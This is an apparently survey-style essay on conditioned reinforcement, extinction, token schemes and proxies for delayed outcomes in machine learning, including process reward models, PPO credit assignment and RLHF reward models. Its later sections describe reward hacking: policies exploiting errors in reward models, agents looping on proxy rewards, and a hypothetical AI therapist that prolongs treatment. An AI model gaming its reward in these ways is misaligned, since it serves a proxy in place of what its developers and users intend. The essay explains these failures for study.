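Williams, Ploog and Bell (1995), in *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance*, trained pigeons on two chains, each with three signals leading to food. They then trained the birds on the last signal of each chain alone, still giving food after one but not after the other. Finally, they returned the birds to the full chains, with no food at the end of either.

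During the first session, the birds responded similarly to the middle signals of the two chains. A difference developed only in later sessions, and only if the last signals were still part of the chains. This fits the idea that a signal loses value only after being followed by the worthless signal. Without the last signals, responding also faded faster in the middle of a chain than at the start, as expected if the loss of value moves backwards through the chain.

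The results for the first signals fit the rule less well. The rule predicts that the loss should eventually reach them, but responding to them faded at the same rate in both chains throughout. Food had stopped in both chains, so responding may have died out before a difference could appear. Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from the experiment by Dunn and colleagues. A signal that loses its link to food can become less attractive within a session or two of choices while earlier steps in a long chain remain unaffected for some time.

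### Tokens and the wait to spend them

Tokens are conditioned reinforcers that an animal or person can collect and exchange later. A token system sets how the learner earns tokens, when they can be exchanged, and for what. Earning, waiting and exchanging form a chain. In *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement*, Kelleher and Gollub (1962) analysed token studies together with chains of signals.

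Before the psychologist Roger Kelleher's work, researchers generally studied conditioned reinforcers while an animal was still learning or after the food had stopped, and they found weak, short-lived effects. Later experimenters kept pairing the stimuli with food during the test and found more robust effects. Much of the apparent weakness may therefore have come from extinction during the earlier tests.

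Delay can make a token less attractive even if it can always be exchanged for food. By Mazur's formula, with K at 1, lengthening the wait for food from ten seconds to a minute reduces a token's value by about 82%. In a 1996 experiment, pigeons earned lights as tokens and traded them for food. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Token reinforcement, choice, and self-control in pigeons*, an online summary, the wait to trade affected the birds' choices more than the wait to earn. Behaviorist Book Club's *Determinants of pigeons' choices in token-based self-control procedures* likewise recommends keeping the exchange delay short, based on a 2003 experiment. Both are summaries written for practitioners, which are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves.

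In 2001 Moore and colleagues identified two faults in a failing scheme that gave patients on a psychiatric ward tokens for good behaviour. Patients waited too long to exchange their tokens, and the rules, such as "be nice", were too vague. Shortening the delay helped more than clarifying the rules. The analysis was informal and covered only one facility.

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) cites meta-analyses that found large average effects for classroom token schemes, though the effects varied with the exchange schedule and with what the tokens bought. It also cites a review in which only 18 of 96 studies described all the main parts of their procedure in enough detail to replicate, so it is hard to tell from the published studies how much exchange a scheme needs.

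This evidence does not measure how quickly tokens lose their value as rewards once they can no longer be exchanged. To measure this, an experimenter would have to stop the exchange without warning and record how long the learners kept earning tokens. Studies of delay show only that a token is worth less when people or animals must wait longer to spend it.

### Why an extinguished cue can recover

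Animals that have stopped responding to a cue behave as though they retain some of the earlier learning. The formula doesn't account for this, because it represents a cue's value as a single number, and nothing of the earlier learning remains once that number is near zero. A rat that has learned about a cue in one chamber and stopped responding to it in another often responds again when it returns to the first, which psychologists call renewal. The response can also come back after a few days without a change of place, which they call spontaneous recovery.

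*Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* describes an experiment in which Brooks and Bouton presented a visual cue while rats were learning that a tone no longer led to food. When they presented the cue again six days later, the rats' response to the tone recovered less. They also found, in a similar experiment, that the cue prevented renewal. The cue seems to have reminded the rats of extinction.

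The usual explanation of extinction is that the rat keeps the old link between tone and food and also learns that the tone does not lead to food here and now. This would explain why the response can recover and why a reminder can bring it back. Suppose the old learning has a value of 10 and the new learning has a value of −10 in the extinction chamber. The total there is 0, so the rat ignores the tone. If only half of the new learning carries over to another chamber, the total is 5 and the response returns. A rule that stores one number for each cue cannot produce this pattern because it cannot hold a different value for each place.

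The basic idea of learning from error may still be right. When two cues appear together, the Rescorla–Wagner rule adds their values, so the missing food produces a larger error. If each cue is still worth 2 and α is 0.1, a cue loses 0.2 when presented alone and 0.4 when presented with the other. *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake* tested this with rats that pressed a lever for sugar water during certain cues. After two days of extinction, the experimenters presented one cue alone and another together with a third. A week later, responding recovered more for the cue they had presented alone. Evidently, extinction can be deeper for one cue than for another even when the animal has stopped responding to both.

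People's responses to food cues often fade only partly. *Learned Overeating*, a review, describes laboratory studies in which people's desire to eat declined as a food cue repeatedly appeared without food. By the end, many still felt a stronger desire to eat after that cue than after one that had never signalled food. This happened even when experimenters told them that no food would follow, so the remaining desire cannot have depended entirely on expecting to eat.

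### Cues that resist extinction

Köksal, Kumru and Domjan (2017), in *Resistance to Extinction and Psychopathology*, discuss one reason why desire might outlast expectation. Some researchers distinguish learning that a cue predicts an outcome from coming to like the cue because it accompanied that outcome. The paper gives the example of a man who hears a song coming from his home whenever his girlfriend has arrived. If he then hears it a few times and finds the house empty, he stops expecting her when he hears it, but he may go on liking the song for years.

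On this account, extinction requires an unmet expectation, so a cue that brings something pleasant to mind without leading anyone to expect it would not extinguish. But Köksal and colleagues point out that studies of liking for such cues have mostly asked people what they like, while studies of extinction usually record what animals do. Some of the apparent difference in durability may come from this difference in method. Researchers also disagree about whether there are two kinds of learning.

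A simpler reason a cue's effect can last is that the learner never finds out the cue has stopped predicting anything. An anxious person who leaves as soon as a feared situation begins never sees that nothing bad happens, so n in the formula stays at zero. This is less likely with reward, since an animal that likes a cue will usually seek it out and discover that the food is missing.

In an experiment reported by Köksal and colleagues, male Japanese quail learned that a terrycloth object appeared before they could mate with a female. All the birds came to approach the object, and about half tried to copulate with it. The experimenters then stopped presenting the female and used the object to train responses to a light. The birds that had copulated with the object kept doing so and learned to respond to the light. The others soon lost interest in the object and learned little about the light.

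For the persistent birds, the object seems to have become a substitute for the outcome. The experimenters did not assign birds to the two groups, though, so the persistent ones may have differed from the start, for example in sexual motivation. Sexual learning in quail may also be unusually durable, so the result is weak evidence of how long a light would keep a hungry rat pressing a lever.

A second-order cue can keep its effect even after the cue it was paired with loses its own. Rigoli describes experiments in which rats learned that one cue came before an electric shock and then that a second cue came before the first. The experimenters then presented the first cue without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second cue.

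Temporal-difference learning predicts this result without assuming a hidden memory of the shock, because the second cue has its own stored value and the experimenters did not present it while they extinguished the first. The second cue should lose its value later, as the rats learn that it now leads to a harmless cue. Renewal is stronger evidence that extinction leaves old learning intact, because the response returns to the extinguished cue itself.

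### What no one has tested for acquired rewards

Almost all the evidence on recovery concerns responses that a cue triggers, such as going to a food cup, or work that an animal does for real food. Rigoli treats it as an open question whether a cue that has stopped working as a reward can regain that power in a new place or after some time. The 2011 experiment does not settle this, because the rats had their extinction sessions and their lever test in the same chamber. An experimenter could run the extinction sessions in a second chamber and the lever test in the first. If the rats then pressed the lever for the old food sound, that would show that extinction had not erased the sound's power to reinforce.

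Studies of relapse often omit the cue during extinction, so they don't test whether it loses its value without the outcome. In *Effect of Cafeteria Diet History on Cue-, Pellet-Priming-, and Stress-Induced Reinstatement*, female rats pressed a lever for pellets that arrived with a tone and a light. The experimenters then extinguished the pressing without the tone or light, and tested whether these cues would bring it back. If the cues restore pressing after such a procedure, it may be because they never lost their value.

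Rigoli also suggests that acquired rewards may be hardest to lose when people learn them early, and cites research in which people largely kept the ethical values of their youth. This evidence is very different from conditioning experiments with lights and levers. Adults may keep their values because friends and family still reward them, in which case the pairing between the values and the reward never stopped.

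## Predictors of late outcomes in machine learning

In the 1950s, computer programs were learning from stand-ins for delayed outcomes. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a program that chose its moves by looking a few turns ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces the program had than its opponent. The program could rarely look ahead to the end of the game, so the score stood in for a win or a loss.

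The program adjusted the weights as it played. On each turn, it compared the score it had given its previous position with a new score, which it calculated by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the program had probably undervalued the earlier position. It then gave more weight to the features that had counted in that position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. This moved an early estimate towards a later one based on more information, as in temporal-difference learning. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the program the earliest and best-known use of such a method.

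A program trained only to make its successive guesses agree may learn nothing about winning. Samuel pointed out that its guesses would always agree if the score just counted the squares on the board, since that number never changes. To prevent this, he fixed the term for piece advantage so that the program could not change it. If he had given that term the wrong sign, the program would have become better at giving its pieces away.

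Actual wins and losses also affected the learning. The learner played against a copy whose weights stayed the same throughout each game. When the learner won, the copy took over its weights. After a few losses, usually three, the program set the learner's largest weight to zero, in case the learning had gone wrong. In 28 games with an improved version, the learner won 18, drew six and lost four, though Samuel cautioned that these were too few games to show that the learning was stable. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue, he reported that even players below master level had found the weak points of a later version and led it into positions where it played very badly.

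Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) described a similar idea in terms borrowed from animal learning. A trainer rewards a machine, and an added device learns which signals tend to precede the reward, then delivers its own reward whenever they appear. Minsky called this secondary reinforcement, another name for conditioned reinforcement. If still earlier signals could become rewarding in the same way, the machine might work through a chain of subproblems without the trainer. But it would then be acting on rewards it had generated itself, and Minsky warned that "the values of the system may drift to a non-adaptive condition".

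### Predicting through an early signal

Samuel's program had a better guess to learn from after a single move, but an online shop may have to wait months for an outcome. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a shop that wants to recommend ebooks that customers will finish within 90 days. The shop adds new books every day, and it has no results for a new book during that book's first 90 days. But one day after each sale, it can see how far the customer has read.

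The shop can split its forecast into two parts. One part predicts the early signal from the book, and the other predicts the outcome from the early signal. If x is the book, z the early signal and y the outcome, the forecast is

P(y | x) = Σ g(y | z) h(z | x)

with the sum running over all possible early signals. Here h is the probability that this book produces signal z, and g is the probability that signal z leads to outcome y.

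Suppose that, for older books, 60% of customers who read at least a third on the first day finished the book, compared with 10% of the others. A new book sells 50 copies, and 20 of the buyers read a third of it on the first day. The day after the sales, before anyone's 90 days are up, the shop can estimate that about 30% of buyers will finish (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30).

Mann and colleagues call this a factored forecaster. It can revise h every day but g only when outcomes arrive. Every book contributes to the same g, so the forecast for a new book can draw on what the shop has learned from the others. A direct forecaster ignores the early signal and learns the link between each book and its outcomes.

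The formal version of the problem divides time into rounds. At the start of each round, an item appears and the forecaster makes a prediction. The early signal arrives at the end of that round, in time for the next prediction about the same item. The outcome arrives D rounds later, so D measures the delay as a number of predictions. For a popular new item on a large site, a week's delay can mean millions of predictions before the first outcome arrives.

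Mann and colleagues compare forecasters by their regret, which is their total extra loss compared with the best fixed forecaster in hindsight. The loss on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 1.2 if it was 30%.

With N different items and a delay of D, the direct forecaster's worst-case regret grows with D × N, because it may have to wait out the delay separately for each item. The factored forecaster's regret grows with D + N, because it waits for outcomes only to learn a single link that applies to every item. The number of possible early signals multiplies both terms, so a more detailed signal increases this regret. If items come from a fixed distribution instead of a worst-case order, the direct forecaster's regret also grows with D + N.

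### When the early signal beats waiting

Mann and colleagues first tested the forecasters on simulated data, with 1,000 rounds and a delay of 100. The factored forecaster did well throughout, but the direct one did poorly when the same item came up many times in a row. The factored forecaster could still do better on such runs when random noise replaced a quarter of the early signals. When noise replaced all of them, it did much worse than the direct forecaster in most cases.

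The next test used about 8,300 software projects on GitHub. The task was to predict whether programmers would change a project's code at least three times in the following three weeks. The early signal was the number of changes in the first week, grouped as none, one or more than one. After four and a half weeks, the experimenters switched from mostly inactive projects to active ones. The forecasters that used the early signal recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct forecaster.

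However, the same number of changes in the first week meant something different for an active project than for an inactive one. The factored forecaster had only one g for both, so some of its error remained. Mann and colleagues therefore tested another version, which adds a correction for each item:

P(y | x) = Σ (1 + d(y | x, z)) g(y | z) h(z | x)

The correction d starts near zero and changes as outcomes arrive. A new item therefore gets a quick forecast based on the early signal, which d can later adjust if the item is unusual. On the GitHub data, this version had lower loss than the plain factored forecaster.

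They also used records from a large online marketplace to predict what customers would have done with an item a week after acquiring it, with what customers had done after two days as the early signal. When new items kept appearing, both forecasters that used the signal, the plain factored one and the corrected one, beat the direct forecaster. When the mix of items changed only slowly, the direct forecaster beat the plain factored one and did about as well as the corrected one.

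Using an early signal therefore helps most when new items keep arriving. With a stable set of items, the direct forecaster has time to learn from the outcomes, and an imperfect signal can only add error. These experiments tested forecasts on past data. A shop that used the forecasts to choose its recommendations would also change which books people read, and it might favour books that start well and disappoint later.

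### When the early signal points the wrong way

The plain factored forecaster is exact only if the early signal contains everything about the item that matters for the outcome. In symbols,

P(y | z, x) = P(y | z)

When x is an action, such as a teaching method, this is the surrogate condition. Under it, the action can have a large effect on the outcome, but only by changing the early signal. The condition failed to some extent in both of the real data sets that Mann and colleagues used.

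A failure can do more than make the forecast less accurate. Suppose a tutor teaches 200 pupils with a new method that has more jokes and easier exercises, while another 200 have the old lessons. The early signal is whether a pupil rates the lessons highly, and the outcome is whether the pupil passes next summer's test.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who rate the lessons highly | 100 | 180 |
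| Of these, pupils who pass | 80 (80%) | 99 (55%) |
| Pupils who rate the lessons poorly | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, pupils who pass | 40 (40%) | 5 (25%) |
| All pupils who pass | 120 (60%) | 104 (52%) |

Before the summer, the school knows how ratings relate to results only under the old method. It forecasts a pass rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% for the new method, a large improvement on 60%. The true rate is 52%. Collecting more ratings would not have helped, because the school was already right that 90% of pupils like the new lessons. It wrongly assumed that ratings would relate to results in the same way under the new method.

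Ratings predict results under both methods, since pupils who like their lessons pass more often than those who don't. But the surrogate condition also requires that pupils who give the same rating have the same chance of passing under either method. Here the chance is 80% under one and 55% under the other. A school that checked only the correlation within each method would miss this difference and might conclude that ratings are a good guide.

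A forecaster that assumes the same link between ratings and results for both methods would still choose the wrong one after the test results arrive. Across all 400 pupils, 64% of those who gave high ratings passed, compared with 37.5% of those who gave low ones. From these averages, the forecaster would predict a pass rate of about 61% for the new method and 51% for the old, although the old method actually had the higher pass rate. A separate correction for each method would fix this, but the school would first need a summer's results for that method.

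The school could also collect a better early signal. Mann and colleagues suggest that a shop could combine how far a customer has read with the length of the book, so that page 100 of a short book counts differently from page 100 of a long one. The school could combine the rating with a quiz on last month's work. If the quiz measures what the easy exercises fail to teach, pupils with the same rating and quiz result might have similar chances under both methods. The school would still need at least one set of summer results to check this.

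### Scoring the steps of a solution

A language model working on a maths problem has a similar difficulty on a much shorter timescale. It writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and may write thousands before it reaches a final answer. A computer can check that answer quickly, but a single mark for the whole solution doesn't show which step went wrong.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of scoring a solution. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps so far. Some process reward models judge whether a step is correct in itself. Others estimate the chance that a solution containing the step will end in the right answer, so their scores are a kind of value estimate.

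Developers can estimate this chance by having a language model finish the solution many times from the same point and counting the right answers. If eight of ten attempts succeed from the end of step two but only two of ten from the end of step three, step three probably contains a mistake.

This chance can differ from the step's correctness. A correct step may have a low chance of success because it begins a long calculation that the model usually gets wrong. If the model usually notices and fixes its mistakes, a step containing one may still have a high chance. Developers must also decide what counts as a step, and there is no obvious unit because models write in such different styles. Liu and colleagues describe methods that score every token and others that merge neighbouring steps.

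Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among solutions a language model has already written, provided their step scores are reliable. The benefit is less clear when developers use the scores to train the model, and scoring only the outcome can sometimes work better. Step scores are noisier, perhaps because too few labelled steps are available, and a model in training can learn to exploit their errors. Those errors can do less harm when the scores are used to choose among a few finished solutions than when they guide thousands of updates that favour high-scoring steps.

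### Refitting the step scores during training

Like other value estimates, scores for a step's chance of success go out of date when the policy changes. Suppose training improves a language model's algebra, so that it gets the right answer from a certain step 80% of the time instead of 20%. A process reward model fitted before that training still scores the step at about 0.2, so it steers the language model away from an approach that now works.

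The language model may also begin to write solutions unlike any the process reward model learned from. According to Liu and colleagues, many reward models score less reliably when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Less reliable scores leave more room for overoptimisation.

If a computer can check the final answers, developers can keep refitting the process reward model. The language model writes a batch of solutions, the computer marks the answers, and the process reward model learns from the marks before scoring the next batch. If a step stops leading to right answers, its score falls. This resembles extinction, and it can happen only because the process reward model keeps getting new marks.

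*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods, PRIME (2025) and iStar (2026), that alternate between updating the process reward model and updating the language model. Both use an implicit process reward model, which avoids the expense of labelling individual steps.

PRIME gets its step scores by comparing two language models, one of which stays fixed as a reference. Developers train the other so that the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a solution predicts whether its answer is right. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over the solution's tokens, so each token gets a score of its own:

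score of token t = β log [P(token t) / P_ref(token t)]

Both probabilities depend on the problem and the earlier tokens, and β scales the score. If the reference model gives a token a 20% chance, the trained model gives it 40% and β is 1, the token scores log 2, or about 0.69. The sum of the token scores is the score for the whole solution, and only this total can be tested against the marks.

Many sets of token scores add up to the same total, so the model cannot learn from a single marked solution which token deserved the credit. It has to learn this from many solutions that share some steps and differ in others. A step that appears in few solutions may get an inaccurate score even when the totals are accurate.

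Refitting also needs a quick, reliable check. A developer may be able to mark a batch of maths answers within minutes, whereas the school has to wait until next summer. But checking only the final answer also passes solutions that reached the right number by faulty reasoning, so refitting on those marks may train the process reward model to score the faulty steps highly. Reward models trained on human preferences usually have no such automatic check.

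### How the final reward shrinks on its way back

Even an accurate mark for the final answer may have almost no direct effect on how a model learns to write the beginning of a solution. This can happen in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training language models. A critic estimates the value of the text so far, and PPO makes a token more likely if things went better after it than the critic expected. That difference is the token's advantage, which developers usually calculate with generalised advantage estimation:

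Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is a temporal-difference prediction error, which is the change in the critic's estimate after a token plus any reward that arrived. The discount factor γ is often 1 for language models. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors get.

If the only reward comes at the last token, T, it enters only the last prediction error. With γ at 1, its weight in the advantage of an earlier token t is λ^(T−t). With λ = 0.95, a common choice, the weight halves about every 14 tokens back from T.

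| λ | 10 tokens before the end | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.00004 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shrinking is meant to reduce noise. With λ at 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before that token, so a good opening is penalized for a mistake in the last line. A smaller λ gives most of the weight to changes in the critic's estimate soon after the token. If a good step raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, the error of 0.4 counts in full for the token that caused it, however far that token is from the end.

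This works only if the critic's estimate rises after a good step. Suppose the estimate stays at 0.5 throughout, and the answer is right and earns a reward of 1. The only prediction error is 0.5, at the end. A decisive token 200 places earlier gets a credit of about 0.00002 when λ is 0.95, compared with 0.5 when λ is 1.

The critic can have the same problem. Developers often use the same λ to calculate its training targets, so its estimates for early steps hardly respond to the final reward. They improve only as accurate estimates spread back from the end, much as value spread from the click to the light and then to the tone. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) reports that this decay of the reward significantly hampers the critic's learning. It differs from extinction and proxy drift because the final reward still arrives.

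*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that when researchers trained models on long reasoning with standard PPO settings, performance on test problems fell and answers became much shorter as training began. The paper treats the shorter answers as the root cause because longer answers tend to go with better performance on complex problems. That correlation alone does not prove that the shortening caused the decline, since a faulty critic could have caused both.

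The standard settings included λ = 0.95 and starting the critic as a copy of a trained reward model. Both models assign a number to a response, but the reward model is meant to score finished answers. It may give a half-written proof a low score even when the proof is going well and the critic should value it highly.

Developers can correct the starting point by training the critic before the policy. They keep the policy fixed, use it to generate many responses, and train the critic to predict the final reward for each one. *VAPO* (2025) uses this method and starts training the policy only once measures such as the critic's prediction error are satisfactory.

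Another remedy is to use different values of λ for the critic and the policy. Setting λ to 1 for the critic trains its estimate at every token, however early, directly on the final reward. The policy can keep a smaller λ to limit noise. Using 1 for the critic gives up part of the advantage Sutton claimed for temporal-difference methods, that they learn faster and predict better than conventional ones. Noise may be less of a problem for the critic here, because developers can have the model write many more responses and check their answers.

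*VAPO* also adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response. If, for illustration, λ is 1 − 10/L for a response of L tokens, it is 0.95 for 200 tokens and 0.995 for 2,000. The final reward's weight at a token halfway through is then about 0.006 or 0.007 in both cases. With λ fixed at 0.95, the weight halfway through the longer response would be about 5 × 10⁻²³. Even with the adjustment, the weight at the first token is only about 0.00004, so the policy still depends on the critic to evaluate the start of a response.

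Wang and colleagues mention several methods that, instead of using a critic, have the model write a group of responses to the same prompt and then compare their rewards. In the simplest version, every token in a response gets the same credit, which depends on how far the response's reward is above or below the group's average. The final reward counts as much for the first token as for the last, but a useless sentence in a good response gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Minsky had considered dividing the credit for a win equally among a million decisions, and thought it could work only if the decisions were largely independent.

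## Reward models learned from human choices

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but most requests to a chatbot have no single answer to check. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. It is hard to write a formula that scores the egg from the robot's sensor readings, but most people could say which of two attempts was better. Training may take thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to compare samples from less than 1% of the system's interactions, fitted a reward model to their choices and used it to score the rest.

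Chatbot developers use the same method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two of the policy's responses to the same prompt, rather than two attempts at a physical task.

### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

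P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a pupil asks how to add a third and a quarter, and the reward model gives explanation A a score of 2 and explanation B a score of 1. The formula predicts that a person will pick A 73% of the time. With a gap of 2 the figure would be 88%, and with no gap 50%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

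The developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −Σ ln P(chosen over rejected)

This comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training moves the two scores by an amount proportional to the difference between the actual choice and the predicted probability, much as a prediction error changes the value of a cue. Picking A widens the gap between the scores a little, because the model already gave A the higher probability, and picking B narrows it by more. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the gap settles at about 1.

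Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, which excluded the pair. To allow for mistakes, the researchers fitted the reward model on the assumption that there was a 10% chance a person had answered at random. This assumption limits the loss from any one answer to about 3, whereas a wrong click on a pair whose predicted total rewards differ by 10 would otherwise add 10.

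The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the choices cannot determine the zero point. Christiano and colleagues handled this by shifting the scores to average zero.

### Training the policy on the scores

For a chatbot, the developer usually trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

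Here x is a prompt, y is the response, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the score for each nat of divergence from the starting policy. The reward model learned from responses similar to those of the starting policy, so its scores are less reliable for other kinds of responses.

Suppose the starting policy gives explanations A and B equally often, for an average score of 1.5, and β is 0.5. A policy that always gave A would score 2, but its penalty for moving 0.69 nats from the starting policy would be 0.35, leaving 1.65. A policy that gave A 88% of the time would do better, with an average score of 1.88 and a penalty of 0.16, leaving 1.72. With β at 0.1, the best policy would give A almost every time.

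The pupil's result next summer enters this objective only through the foresight of the people who compared the explanations.

### What a choice reveals

When people compare clips that last several steps, the standard modeling assumption is that they prefer the clip whose step rewards add up to the larger total. This total, called the partial return, leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends.

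*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which partial return fails to predict which of two clips people prefer. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward in its clip, while the coming crash has not yet lowered the reward in the first, so the partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash. Most people would surely choose the clip with the scrape.

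Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. If actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the value of a situation to someone who acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose each step costs 1 and the aim is to reach a goal quickly. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But the steps away leave the goal four steps further off than the steps towards it, which gives regrets of 4 and 0. Applying σ to that difference, the regret model predicts that about 98% of people will prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

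Knox and colleagues asked people to choose between clips from a simple grid game, and regret predicted their choices better than partial return did. Policies trained using the regret model also tended to match people's preferences better. But the model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true of people with less expertise.

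Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person scores a clip by its bootstrapped return:

score = sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. A chess fan who cares only about winning will often prefer a clip in which a player captures the opponent's queen, because that usually leads to a win. A teacher might prefer the lesson in which pupils ask more questions, believing that those pupils will remember more next summer. If a developer assumes these choices reflect reward alone, the fitted model may treat captured queens and pupils' questions as good in themselves.

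### How the fit returns value instead of reward

Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited data. Suppose every comparison shows two single steps from the same state s, one to state a and the other to state b. A person who judges by the bootstrapped return scores them r(s) + V(a) and r(s) + V(b). The r(s) cancels, so the person picks the step to a with probability σ(V(a) − V(b)).

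The standard fit assumes that the person added up the rewards of the states shown. If r̂ is the fitted reward, it predicts a probability of σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)), because r̂(s) cancels too. The predictions match the choices only if

r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V(a) − V(b)

If the comparisons link all the states in a chain, r̂ must equal V plus a constant everywhere, so the developer gets the value instead of the intended reward. More comparisons would only bring the fit closer to V. With longer clips, the rewards inside each clip also affect the choice, and r̂ becomes some mixture of reward and value.

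Marklund and colleagues call such a mixture conflation. A fitted reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c r̂ + k = (1 − w) r + w V

The weight w measures the degree of conflation. It is greater than 0 and at most 1, and it equals 1 in the single-step theorem. The constants c and k are included because rescaling or shifting every reward does not change the ranking of policies in the paper's setting.

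The tasks never end, so the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step. The value of a state s, written V(s), is therefore the total amount by which future rewards from s are expected to exceed or fall short of that average if the agent follows the best policy.

### Three states

Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show how much harm a little conflation can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where the reward is a large value M. It then returns to the common state.

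Suppose M is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1/50 per step. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 over this 52-step cycle, or about 0.37 per step, and no policy does better.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it assigns 1 to the intermediate state instead of −1. The cycle yields 21 in proxy reward every 52 steps, about 0.40 per step. Staying at the intermediate state yields 1 per step, so a policy trained on the proxy will stay there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment. The proxy reward is still twenty times as large at the goal as at the intermediate state, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only about once every 52 steps.

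A smaller proxy reward is enough, because staying beats the cycle once the reward in the intermediate state exceeds 20/51, or about 0.39. A proxy that mixes reward with value can pass this threshold. If the common state's value is set to zero, the three states have values of 0, 18.27 and 19.63. The intermediate state's value is high because the goal is one step away. A mixture of 90% reward and 10% value gives about 0.93 there, and the agent stays if the mixture contains more than about 7% value.

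Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make it so sensitive. The agent cannot often visit the state with high reward, and it can often visit a state with high value but poor reward. If the agent left the common state half the time instead of one time in fifty, the cycle would take only four steps and earn 5.25 per step in proxy reward. The agent would then ignore the reward of 1 at the intermediate state. An agent rewarded with value alone would still stay there, because the theorem for that case holds for any chance of leaving the common state if M is large enough.

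They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often treat the disorder by asking patients to resist an urge, such as the urge to wash their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. A reward model fitted to choices between therapy transcripts might reward each short success. The rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, so the highest-scoring policy might be to assign one-minute abstentions indefinitely. A developer who noticed this would presumably correct it, but the next such problem might be harder to notice.

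The mathematics covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to later work. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They do cite a 2018 video-game experiment in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

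### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to find it. Extra rewards for progress along the way, known as reward shaping, can help. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) attributes the gain to a "reward horizon" that concentrates the agent's exploration on the critical part of the task. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks, policies trained on people's choices did better than policies trained on the real reward. They suggest that people's choices may have produced a better-shaped reward.

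Careless shaping can produce the same endless loops as conflation. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In a university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each forward step also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1. By repeating the two steps enough times, the agent can collect more reward than it would get for reaching the goal.

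Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

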